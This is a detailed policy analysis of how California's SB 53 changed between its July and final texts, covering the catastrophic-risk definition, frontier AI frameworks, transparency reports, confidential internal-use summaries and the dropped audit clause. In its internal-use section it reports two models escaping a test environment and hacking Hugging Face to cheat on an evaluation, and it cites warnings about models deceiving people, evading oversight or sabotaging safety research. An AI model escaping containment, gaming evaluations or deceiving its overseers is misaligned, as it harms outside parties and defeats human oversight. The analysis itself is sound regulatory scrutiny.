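The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines what a developer's safety plan covers and much of what the developer must report. At its core, the term means the same in both texts, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, although official summaries often mention only "50 deaths".

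The casualty figure was 100 in the 8 July print and fell to 50 later that month, not on 5 September as the San Francisco Public Press reported. For its 16 July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed amendments that replaced 100 with 50. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a page that tracks the bill's history, records that the committee passed the bill "as amended" that day and that a new print followed on 17 July. The newspaper may have relied on the summary at the start of the July analysis, which describes the 8 July print and so gives the old figure.

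Lowering the casualty figure strengthened the bill because it made more risks count. The committee made this change in July, along with others, so crediting it to September makes the final round of amendments look more balanced than it was.

What did change in September was the kind of event that can count.

| Part of the definition | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any foundation model | A frontier model |
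| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting a cyberattack or assisting in one | Carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime such as murder, extortion or theft if a human did it | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
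| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | The same |
| Exclusions | None | Four |

#### The end of "dangerous capability"

The July text listed the weapons, cyberattack, crime and control entries under a separate term, "dangerous capability", which meant something a model was able to do. The harm in a catastrophic risk had to involve one of these capabilities. The final text drops the term and moves the entries into the definition of catastrophic risk.

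The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked for something like this. In July it complained that "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped and were confusing together. The terms did overlap, but the privacy committee's amendments had just given "dangerous capability" a separate purpose. The amendments required developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks, explain how they would tell when a model had reached a threshold, and assess both during internal use.

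The earlier text set no minimum scale for a dangerous capability. A model that could help with a cyberattack had such a capability, even if nobody expected the attack to injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The final text requires thresholds only for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Merging the two concepts simplified the bill, but it also removed an early warning, because a developer can now set its first threshold much later, at the point where a disaster on that scale becomes plausible.

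#### Cyberattacks and other crimes

The change to the cyberattack clause probably narrows the definition more than any other edit. The July version included attacks in which a model only assisted a human attacker, while the final text requires the model to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

The old wording was broad. The coalition objected that ordinary software can also "assist in a cyberattack", and that criminals already use computers and the internet to cause injuries and financial losses. The July clause on weapons required "expert-level assistance", but the clause on cyberattacks had no such qualification. The drafters could have dealt with the objection by adding one, which would have excluded trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a fraudulent email, but still covered cases in which a model gives an amateur the skills of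 a professional.

Developers have treated assistance as a danger worth measuring. The committee's July analysis quoted Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which reported that the model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Google's more serious level was for a model that people could use "to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks". The test measured help for human attackers, so it fits the July definition but not the final one.

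Staff did not fully update their explanation of the bill to match the new wording. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still justified the definition by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, which once required a skilled computer scientist. The definition had just stopped covering this kind of help, in which a model writes code for a human attacker.

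For other crimes the change was smaller. "Limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which allows less human involvement. The act doesn't define "meaningful". If someone gives an AI agent a target in one sentence and then leaves it to work unsupervised for a week, a court could reasonably decide either way on whether the instruction counts as meaningful human involvement.

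#### One incident or many

The final bill counts only harm from a "single incident", whereas the July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The coalition had called the longer phrase contradictory and said it greatly expanded the bill's scope.

The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" in the July text did expand the bill's scope, and there was a reason to want that, since software can repeat a small crime many times. If a model stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses, the total would be $2 billion. Under the July text, this would have counted as a scheme. Under the final text, a developer can argue that there were 10,000 incidents, each far below $1 billion. A court might still treat one coordinated campaign as a single incident, but the deletion of the phrase makes that harder to argue.

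#### The four exclusions

The final text also lists risks that do not count at all.

The bill excludes risks from information in a model's output that is publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". The other source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion because a competitor's model gives the same information. The exclusion follows the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other technologies already make possible.

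The difficult cases involve scattered information. Suppose that 40 publicly available scientific papers each describe one step in making a pathogen, and a model combines them into working instructions that are not public as a whole. The risk would probably still count, since the committee cited this ability to combine information as a reason to treat frontier models differently from search engines. But the developer judges this first, in its own risk assessment.

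The final bill excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military strike that a model helped to plan, even if it killed hundreds of people. The exclusion does not extend to state or foreign governments, or to unlawful federal activity. Under a separate clause, already in the July text, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

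The bill excludes harm that a frontier model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are one component of a much larger product.

Under the final bill, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to or loss of property. The July text defined property as "tangible or intangible" and counted its loss, so a fall in share price could arguably have qualified. A company worth $500 billion loses $1 billion in value whenever its shares drop by 0.2%, which can happen on an ordinary day. The exclusion is sensible, and it leaves out only shareholders' losses, so stolen money and destroyed equipment still count.

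The exclusions for equity and public information address real flaws in the July definition, but the new wording on cyberattacks narrows the definition more than either exclusion does.

### A human-led hack

Suppose a gang trying to extort money from an electricity company uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in the company's network and write malicious code. The gang's members choose the target, review the model's work and launch each stage of the attack themselves. The attack cuts power across a city for several days, kills 60 people and causes $3 billion in damage.

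A model might assist in a cyberattack that causes harm above both the casualty and the property thresholds. Under the July text, the risk of such an attack is a catastrophic risk if it is foreseeable and the model's help is material.

The final text does not cover this case. The gang supervised the attack throughout, so the clauses on cyberattacks and extortion do not apply. The model gave no help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also did what its users wanted, so it did not evade their control. If the gang had tricked it into ignoring the developer's safeguards, a lawyer might argue that it had evaded the developer's control, but the more natural reading is that the gang evaded the safeguards. Because the case meets none of these conditions, the four exclusions and the number of deaths make no difference.

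Small changes to the example can change whether each text covers it. If the gang gave the model a general goal and left it to choose the target and carry out the attack alone, both texts would probably cover the risk. If the model instead spread the same harm over 30 separate attacks on 30 towns, each causing two deaths and $100 million in damage, the July text would still cover it as a scheme, but the final text might not. If the gang stayed in charge but used the model's expert help to make and release a nerve agent, both texts would cover it.

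The hardest part of the final definition to defend is its different treatment of weapons and cyberattacks. The act treats expert help from a model as a catastrophic risk when a human uses it to build a weapon of mass destruction, such as a nerve agent, but not when a human uses it to shut down a power grid, even if the grid attack kills more people. A developer may still choose to cover human-led hacking in its frontier AI framework, as some companies' own policies already do, but the definition does not require it.

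## What did developers no longer have to publish?

The July text would have required large developers to publish a detailed safety plan, the results of their risk assessments, their reasons for releasing a model, and their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company. The final text still requires a public plan and a public report on each new model, but with much less detail in both. Developers now send summaries of the internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and the public has no right to see them. The amendments also added a few duties, including an explicit duty to follow the plan.

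### From protocol to framework

The July text required a large developer to describe ten subjects "in specific detail" in its safety and security protocol. The frontier AI framework in the enacted text also covers ten subjects, though not the same ten, and the developer has to describe only how it "approaches" them. The table's July column follows the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed for its July hearing, and the last column follows the enacted text.

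| Subject | July protocol | Final framework |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded models | Which models the protocol covers, and how the developer decides to leave others out | No requirement |
| Tests | Testing procedures for misuse, malfunction and loss of control | No separate requirement |
| Thresholds | The thresholds themselves, and how the developer will tell when a model reaches one | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds |
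| Response to a threshold | The action that each threshold triggers | How the developer applies safeguards in light of its assessments |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders could repeat the developer's assessments | No requirement |
| Outside assessors | How, and how much, the developer will use them | How the developer approaches using them |
| Cybersecurity | General practices, and protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of unreleased model weights |
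| Incidents | Monitoring, response, whom the developer will notify and when, and whether it can shut a model down | How the developer identifies and responds to incidents |
| Internal use | Testing procedures, and a reporting schedule in days | How the developer assesses and manages the risk |
| Modified models | When a change is large enough to require a new report | The same |
| Standards and best practices | No requirement | How the developer incorporates them |
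| Internal governance | No requirement | How the developer makes sure that staff carry out the framework |
| Decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | No requirement in the protocol | How the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards first |
| Updates | No requirement | What prompts an update |

The practical difference depends on how a developer reads the word "approaches". A developer might worry that its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Under the July version of the bill, its protocol would have had to explain which tests it runs, what result would lead it to consider the model dangerous, and what it would do then, such as delaying the release until its filters blocked the relevant questions. In a framework, the developer might write that it sets tiered thresholds for chemical weapons, tests each model against them and applies safeguards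 in proportion to the results. That describes an approach, but not in enough detail to predict what the developer will do.

A court might expect a framework to include the thresholds a developer will use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that a framework must include them, and courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear.

The committee had added thresholds to the bill in July partly so that outsiders could check developers' claims. Independent researchers can run a company's test and compare their result with the one at which the company considers a model dangerous, but only if they know both the test and the threshold. The final text doesn't clearly require developers to publish either. The item on reproducibility would have required developers to say whether outsiders could repeat their work, though a developer could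 have complied by saying that nobody could.

The item on shutting models down was no more demanding. It covered only copies the developer owned and controlled, so developers did not have to account for copies that other people had downloaded. A developer could have answered it in a sentence without revealing any obvious trade secret. The trade groups wrote their July letter before the committee added this item and their September letter after the Assembly had deleted it, so neither letter explains why the Assembly did so.

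In July the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the level of detail developers would have to publish. They argued that describing cybersecurity practices in detail would help attackers, and compared it to a bank posting the locations of its cameras and its guards' routines online. They also feared that a developer would have to keep using a safeguard written into its protocol even after a better one became available.

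The July text already dealt with much of this. A developer could redact anything that would endanger its security, and could change its protocol at any time if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The worry about flexibility is stronger for testing procedures, which change so often that a detailed protocol might have needed constant revision. That was a reason to ask for less detail about tests, but not much of a reason to stop asking what a developer will do when a model reaches a threshold.

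In September the trade groups wrote that they appreciated the change in the level of detail, according to the California Legislature's last Assembly floor analysis.

The additions are modest but useful. Under the item on governance, a developer must explain how it will make sure its staff follow the framework. The item on release decisions also covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, so such use needs its own review. The July text covered tests for internal use but not the decision to begin it. The developer must also review its framework at least once a year, whereas the July text let a protocol stand indefinitely.

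The final text adds a finding that not all developers report enough and that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardise it, because each developer still chooses its own thresholds, tests and format, and the amendments removed much of the detail that would have let readers compare companies' plans.

### The duty to follow the framework

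The July text required large developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. The final text adds the words "comply with", so a developer that breaks its own framework clearly breaks the law.

Adding the words "comply with" changed the bill less than it seems, because people on both sides had already read the July text as binding. Bloomberg Law reported that Bauer-Kahan told the July hearing developers would have to follow their protocols, although the bill did not yet contain those words. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about outdated safeguards made sense only if a protocol bound the company that wrote it. The July text also banned false statements about compliance and provided for audits to check it.

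Still, under the old wording, a developer might have argued that it had "implemented" its protocol by setting up the right teams and procedures, even if it ignored them for one release. That argument would be hard to make under the new wording, "comply with".

The duty's effect depends on what a developer promises in its framework. A developer can break a promise to run a particular test before every release, but it can hardly break a promise to test "as appropriate." Making the framework legally binding therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The July text gave them the same reason but limited the vagueness by requiring specific detail. The final text states the duty more explicitly but makes it easier to keep the promises vague.

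A developer can also change its framework. As in the July version of the bill, it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. The act has no rule on whether a developer can rely on the new version during those 30 days, so the public might learn of a weaker rule only after the developer has released a model under it.

### Transparency reports

A developer publishes its framework once and updates it, but it owes a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The July report would have contained:

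- the results of risk assessments by the developer and its contractors, and why the evidence supported those results
- the steps the developer took to deal with the risks it found
- whether the model had reached any of the developer's thresholds, and what the developer did about it
- how much access outside testers had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could tell the public or officials
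- why the developer decided to release the model, how it reached that decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on.

The committee had strengthened the last item in July. The earlier version required developers to give reasons only if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk", which few developers would have admitted. The amended version required reasons every time, although a developer could reuse an old answer if its reasoning had not materially changed.

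The final text no longer requires large frontier developers to explain a decision to release a model or to describe the limitations of their catastrophic risk assessments. It does require them to publish summaries of those assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil their frameworks. They may include these summaries in a system card or model card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

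In July, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had proposed that the Legislature drop the separate report and accept model cards, with "only a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any third-party involvement. The report kept its name, but its contents now largely match that proposal.

Two official descriptions of the final text overstate what it requires. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that reports must include the results of risk assessments, but the act requires only summaries of them. The California Legislature's floor analysis wrote that reports must include "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained", but the act does not include this requirement. Developers may still have to disclose a crossed threshold in practice, because a summary that left it out would probably be misleading, and the act bans misleading statements about catastrophic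 risk.

The deleted clause on outside testers is harder to read into the final text. Suppose a developer gives an outside firm five days with a model, doesn't let it test a version without safeguards, and makes it sign a contract against speaking to regulators. Under the July version of the bill, the developer would have had to disclose all of this in its report. Under the final text, it could simply write that an independent firm tested the model for chemical and biological risks. That would be true, but readers would probably think the test was more thorough than it was.

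The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had objected that detailed reports would expose weaknesses to malicious users and business plans to competitors. This is a fair concern about some test results, such as a description of exactly how a tester got past a safeguard. It hardly applies to how many days a tester had or whether the tester may talk to officials, but the amendments dropped the requirement to publish those details too.

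### What smaller developers must publish

The basic transparency report that every frontier developer must now publish contains seven facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Large frontier developers must publish these facts too, in addition to their summaries.

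Wiener told the September hearing that smaller developers would "disclose basic high level safety details", according to the CalMatters transcript. That description was generous, because nothing on the list requires a developer to say whether it tested for dangerous capabilities or what it found, though the restrictions might include a ban on using the model for weapons research. Most companies would put much of the listed information on an ordinary product page anyway.

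The contact requirement may be the most useful, since it gives researchers who find a dangerous flaw a place to report it. The act also encourages, but does not require, all frontier developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their disclosures.

### Internal use

Developers often use a model inside the company before they release it, and may never release it at all. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered disclosure about internal use especially important because the most serious risks might appear well before release. It quoted the governor's working group, which had warned that a sufficiently capable system might learn to deceive people and get around oversight mechanisms. A transparency report comes too late to warn anyone about such a system because developers publish it only when they release the model.

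The July text required large developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities from internal use. Each developer would set its own schedule, in days, in its protocol. The final text changed who receives the information, how much of it they get and how often.

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | OES, in confidence |
| Content | The assessment, with redactions | A summary |
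| Subject | Catastrophic risk and dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic risk |
| Schedule | Whatever the developer set in its protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to OES |

OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to know what is in them. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which people use to request documents from state agencies. OES publishes a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the summaries, so the public may not see even an aggregate version of them.

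Wiener justified the change at the hearing by saying that the models had not yet been released. There is a good case for keeping assessments of unreleased models confidential, because competitors could learn from a detailed public assessment what a company is about to sell, and thieves could learn which model is worth stealing. But the final clause covers internal use of any frontier model, including one that millions of people already use. The argument for hiding the whole assessment of such a model is much weaker, because the developer's plans for it are no longer secret. The Legislature could have kept public summaries and let developers redact them.

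The argument for publication was that outside experts could judge the assessments, which OES may not be equipped to do. The act requires OES to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. If nobody qualified reads the summaries, sending them to OES instead of publishing them will have removed public scrutiny without replacing it.

The findings at the start of the bill changed in the same direction. The July version warned that companies' internal research could create "a significant information asymmetry" between them and the public. The final version says instead that more information about what frontier AI can do would benefit public trust.

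The trade groups also objected to the confidential version. In their September letter, which the California Legislature reproduced, they called the three-month schedule "unnecessary". They doubted that OES could protect the summaries from criminals and foreign governments, and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe.

Their concern about security is reasonable, because OES will hold summaries from several of the world's leading AI companies, making it a more attractive target than if it held only one. The letter supported this concern by citing the working group's report, which said that developers could publish general details of a risk but should take care with details of particular vulnerabilities. That passage does not quite fit, because it is about publication, and a confidential summary for a state agency reveals far less.

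The complaint about frequency is weaker, since three months is only the default. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to OES. The act does not define "reasonable" or require OES's approval. A yearly schedule might be hard to defend while companies release several models a year, but a six-month schedule might well count as reasonable. The final text is still stricter about timing than the July text, which set no default and did not require the schedule to be reasonable.

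Neither text specifies how often a developer must carry out assessments. A quarterly summary can cover only the assessments a developer has done, so their frequency depends on the developer's framework.

Internal use became a more pressing subject in 2026. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

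The act doesn't define "internal use", so a developer might argue that a model being tested is not yet in use and that the quarterly summaries need not cover it. OpenAI's proposal would directly impose duties during testing, but monitoring alone would not give the public more information. OpenAI voluntarily announced, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could improve security. The final text would have let OpenAI share its assessment of such a model only with OES.

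### Redactions

The rules on redaction barely changed. Under both texts, a developer may remove information from a published document if necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years.

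Industry groups twice asked for more freedom to withhold information, but the Legislature did not change the clause. In July the Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for the right to redact any confidential or proprietary information, and the Chamber of Progress warned that even explaining a redaction could reveal something sensitive. In September the trade groups argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing such information, rather than required to disclose it in principle and then justify each redaction.

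However, the shift to summaries gave developers much of the same benefit. Readers can see that a redacted test result is missing and find out roughly why, but they may have no sign that a result left out of a summary ever existed. The company does not have to justify the omission, and the five-year rule on keeping redacted information does not apply. A developer that wants to hide embarrassing information would therefore usually do better to leave it out of a summary than to redact it.

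### False statements and good faith

The July text banned large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their protocols. The final text extends the ban on false statements about risk and its management to every frontier developer, and keeps the ban on false statements about compliance for large ones. It also adds an exception for any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

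The exemption covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. For example, it applies if a developer reports that its model cannot help with biological weapons and later discovers a fault in a test that experts had considered sound. If an executive sincerely says the same thing without reading test results that show the opposite, the statement may be in good faith but isn't reasonable, and the developer has broken the law.

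In July, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked that the ban cover only intentional falsehoods or, failing that, only intentional and reckless ones. The Attorney General would then have had to prove what someone at the company was thinking, and careless false statements would have been legal. The exemption in the final text is narrower and seems a fair compromise, because tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable and a company that risks punishment for every honest error has a reason to publish as little as possible.

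The exemption covers only statements. Good faith does not excuse a developer that breaks its framework by mistake.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Many large developers had published safety plans before the law required them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Capability thresholds come first in its list of elements the policies share. The committee called thresholds "ubiquitous" when it added them to the bill in July. It cited OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The final text still requires developers to describe thresholds, but in less detail than the July text did.

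OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 shows how much a company may disclose beyond the minimum. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53.

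OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this interpretation in the model's safety report, published with the model. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

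Together, these statements cover several items from the July transparency report. OpenAI disclosed the threshold the model had reached, its reason for not applying the extra safeguards, part of its decision process and an important limitation of its tests. The final text does not expressly require any of these, though an honest summary might include some of them.

OpenAI's framework clearly lacked one item that the July version of the bill would have required, a specific and detailed statement of what OpenAI would do when a model reached each threshold. OpenAI called the framework's wording on this point "ambiguous" and clarified it only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. If he is right, the problem was compliance rather than disclosure. The final text also did not require OpenAI to publish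 how much access outside testers had or what limits it placed on them, and Nolan does not report either.

The dispute also shows a limit of the good-faith exemption. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed that its framework did not require the safeguards, the exemption would protect its statements that it had complied, but whether it had complied would still depend on what the framework meant. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

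Anthropic has reduced its exposure to this kind of dispute by keeping two documents. It was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In a post on 19 December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its framework under SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes capability tiers, safeguards, model weight protection and incident response.

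Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Anthropic can therefore set more ambitious goals in the policy without necessarily making each one a legal duty. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both the policy and the framework SB 53 requires.

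## What happened to the independent audit requirement?

The July text would have made large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety plans. The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed this requirement on 29 August 2025, a week before the floor rewrite, without giving a reason. Under the final text, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any.

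### What the auditors would have checked

The audit clause was among the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed for its July hearing. From 1 January 2030, and at least once a year after that, a large developer had to retain "an independent third-party auditor" to report on two matters:

- whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety and security protocol, with any instances of substantial noncompliance in the previous year
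- any instances where the protocol was too unclear for anyone to determine whether the developer had complied.

The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus any other materials the auditor reasonably needed. The auditor would have had to employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the technical safety of foundation models. The developer would have had to keep the full report for five years. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome. An auditor that knowingly misrepresented or left out a material fact would have broken the law and risked a small fine.

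The public would have learned little from the audits. The summaries would have been exempt from the Public Records Act, and the Attorney General's yearly report would have covered them only in anonymised and aggregated form. If the law applied to five companies, readers might have learned that one had seriously breached its protocol, but not which one. But the Attorney General would have known and could have investigated.

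The audit tested whether a developer had followed its own protocol, not whether its models were safe. Suppose a developer promised in its protocol to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay the release of any model that scored above 80%. The auditor would check that the developer had run every test, recorded the scores honestly and delayed releases when required. A developer that had done so would pass even if the test was too easy to reveal anything or the 80% threshold was recklessly high. The word "substantially" also left room for small lapses, such as finishing a report a day late.

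The second part of the audit, on clarity, might have been the more useful one. The auditor would have had to list any promise that was too unclear to check, which would have weakened the incentive to write a vague plan. The clause set no penalty for vagueness, but a company might not have wanted the Attorney General to read about its unclear promises every year.

Even if the audit requirement had survived, it would not have helped in the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the first audits were still almost four years away. In that dispute, OpenAI called wording in its framework ambiguous. An auditor reading the framework a year earlier might have flagged the passage before a release depended on it.

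### The case for audits

In its July analysis, the committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. A developer that reports following its own published plan is the only source for that claim. The committee considered outside verification a key part of the working group's "trust but verify" advice that the bill had not yet adopted.

Staff also noted that the vetoed SB 1047 had included audits, and that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, required them too. (In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills again but left out the passage on audits, so the July description of the New York bill may have been out of date.)

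The committee's historical example was less convincing. The working group had discussed energy companies whose internal research predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm, and had suggested that independent assessment could have helped policymakers respond. Committee staff went further and wrote that independent audits could have altered the course of the climate crisis. An audit like the one in SB 53 probably would not have done so, because the auditor would have checked whether the companies were following their published plans rather than examined their scientists' findings.

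A better argument for the requirement was that it would help create a market for auditors. Few people will train as AI auditors, and few firms will build the expertise, if no company has to hire them. A legal duty with a known start date means they will have customers. The committee therefore saw the clause partly as industrial policy and delayed the first audits until 2030, which gave the market what it called a "four-year runway". It also quoted the working group's view that verified disclosures could help careful companies by letting them prove that they met good standards and by making rivals with lower standards easier to spot.

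### The case against

The main objection to the audit requirement was that nobody was ready to do the audits. The committee acknowledged comments on the working group's draft that evaluators were immature and standards were missing. It also acknowledged a complaint that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Similar concerns about the auditing market had come up that year over three other California bills, AB 1018, SB 420 and AB 1405, two of them written by the committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan.

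Those comments were mostly about evaluating models, though some commenters called it auditing. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a hard scientific problem, and experts disagree about how to do it, but checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is closer to ordinary compliance work. The auditor already has a standard, the company's own protocol, and mostly needs test logs, emails and meeting minutes rather than the model itself. The clause gave auditors a right to such records.

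The objection still has some force. A company might promise "rigorous" testing in its protocol, and only someone with technical knowledge could judge whether it had delivered it. Two auditors might disagree, and the bill named no professional body or set of rules to settle the disagreement. It's also unclear whether "materials" would have included access to a model when an auditor needed to repeat a test.

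The developer would also have chosen and paid the auditor, and the July text did not define "independent", but this weakness got less attention. The working group had distinguished independent evaluators from "second-party contractors", and an auditor on a yearly contract looks more like the latter. The fine and the requirement for a fair summary gave some protection against an auditor that wanted to please its client, but the clause followed the working group's advice less closely than the committee suggested.

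None of these problems obviously called for deleting the clause in 2025. The Legislature had more than four years to define independence, adopt standards or postpone the start date if too few auditors had appeared. Deleting the clause also removed the promise of future customers meant to bring auditors into the market. The best argument for deletion is probably that a legislature shouldn't require a service that barely exists and hope it will be good enough by the deadline. A bad audit could give false reassurance, much as Newsom had worried SB 1047 would.

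### When and why the clause disappeared

The Appropriations Committee removed the audit requirement in the first round of amendments, not in the floor rewrite of 5 September. According to the CalMatters transcript, the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, announced on 29 August that SB 53 would pass "as amended to strike the third party audit requirement". She announced the higher revenue threshold in the same sentence, which confirms that the committee made that change too.

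The floor analysis of the 2 September version of the bill fits this account. In July, staff had listed six main ways in which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was strengthening the bill, the sixth being audits. The committee's later analysis kept the first five, with the new revenue figure, and dropped audits.

Wicks gave no reason for the change, but the motive is unlikely to have been saving the state money. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the state's main extra task, reading and reporting on a few summaries a year, would not have begun until 2030.

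Wicks's wording is weak evidence that the committee, not Wiener, proposed the cut. For the Wiener bills immediately before and after SB 53 on her list, she announced "author's amendments" or "author amendments", but for SB 53 she said only "as amended". Wiener may still have agreed to the cut beforehand.

The only official explanation for the removal of the audit requirement is the privacy committee's general statement in September that the changes addressed opposition concerns. The removal is first on the committee's list of those changes. This is good evidence that opponents disliked the audits, but it doesn't show which opponents objected or what they said. The trade groups' letters don't help much, because they wrote the first on 12 July, four days before the committee added the audit clause, and the second after the clause had been removed.

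Companies may well have asked in private for the audit requirement to be removed. In early September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office and not in public. It listed complaints about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. An annual audit could have prompted the first two, but the article did not connect any of them to the deletion.

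The governor's staff may also have been involved in removing the audits, but the evidence is weaker than for their involvement in the floor rewrite. Wiener and Adam Billen of Encode linked the talks with the administration to the final round of amendments, and the audit requirement had been removed one round earlier.

Removing the audits also moved the bill further from the working group's recommendations, as the privacy committee's staff pointed out in their analysis for the September hearing. At the hearing, Wiener didn't mention the audits when he summarized the changes, and the CalMatters transcript doesn't record anyone else mentioning them, even though the same committee had added them to the bill eight weeks before.

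### What remains in the final text

Large frontier developers must still describe in their frameworks their approach to using outside evaluators, and summarise in each transparency report how much those evaluators were involved.

A developer could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. That would be embarrassing, and customers or journalists might ask why, so the provisions give companies some reason to use them. But the company writes the account of what the evaluators did, and the act doesn't require the evaluators to report anything to the state.

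The July audit would have checked whether a developer followed its own framework, which even a thorough evaluation of its models would not test. For example, a framework might promise that no more than 50 employees will handle the weights of an unreleased model, when 300 can copy them. A compliance auditor would have asked for the company's access records first. An outside firm might spend a month testing the model's hacking skills and never learn of the problem, because it would have no reason to look at those records.

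A good internal compliance team, set up under the framework's governance item, might find the same 300 employees. But it would report to the company's own managers, and the act does not require it to tell anyone outside the company.

Transformer concluded that the bill had become more "trust" than "verify", and that catching a company in a breach would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. That slightly overstates the reliance on insiders, since outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published reports, and a watchdog group, not a whistleblower, made the public complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But this comparison can reveal only breaches that show up in published documents. An outside evaluator who noticed a hidden breach would lack the whistleblower protection that the July text had offered contractors.

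### Auditing in late 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the Trump administration's AI task force to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post). The agreement is part of a federal effort separate from SB 53. The deadline is one of four that the task force and the companies set for the goals of an existing accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding.

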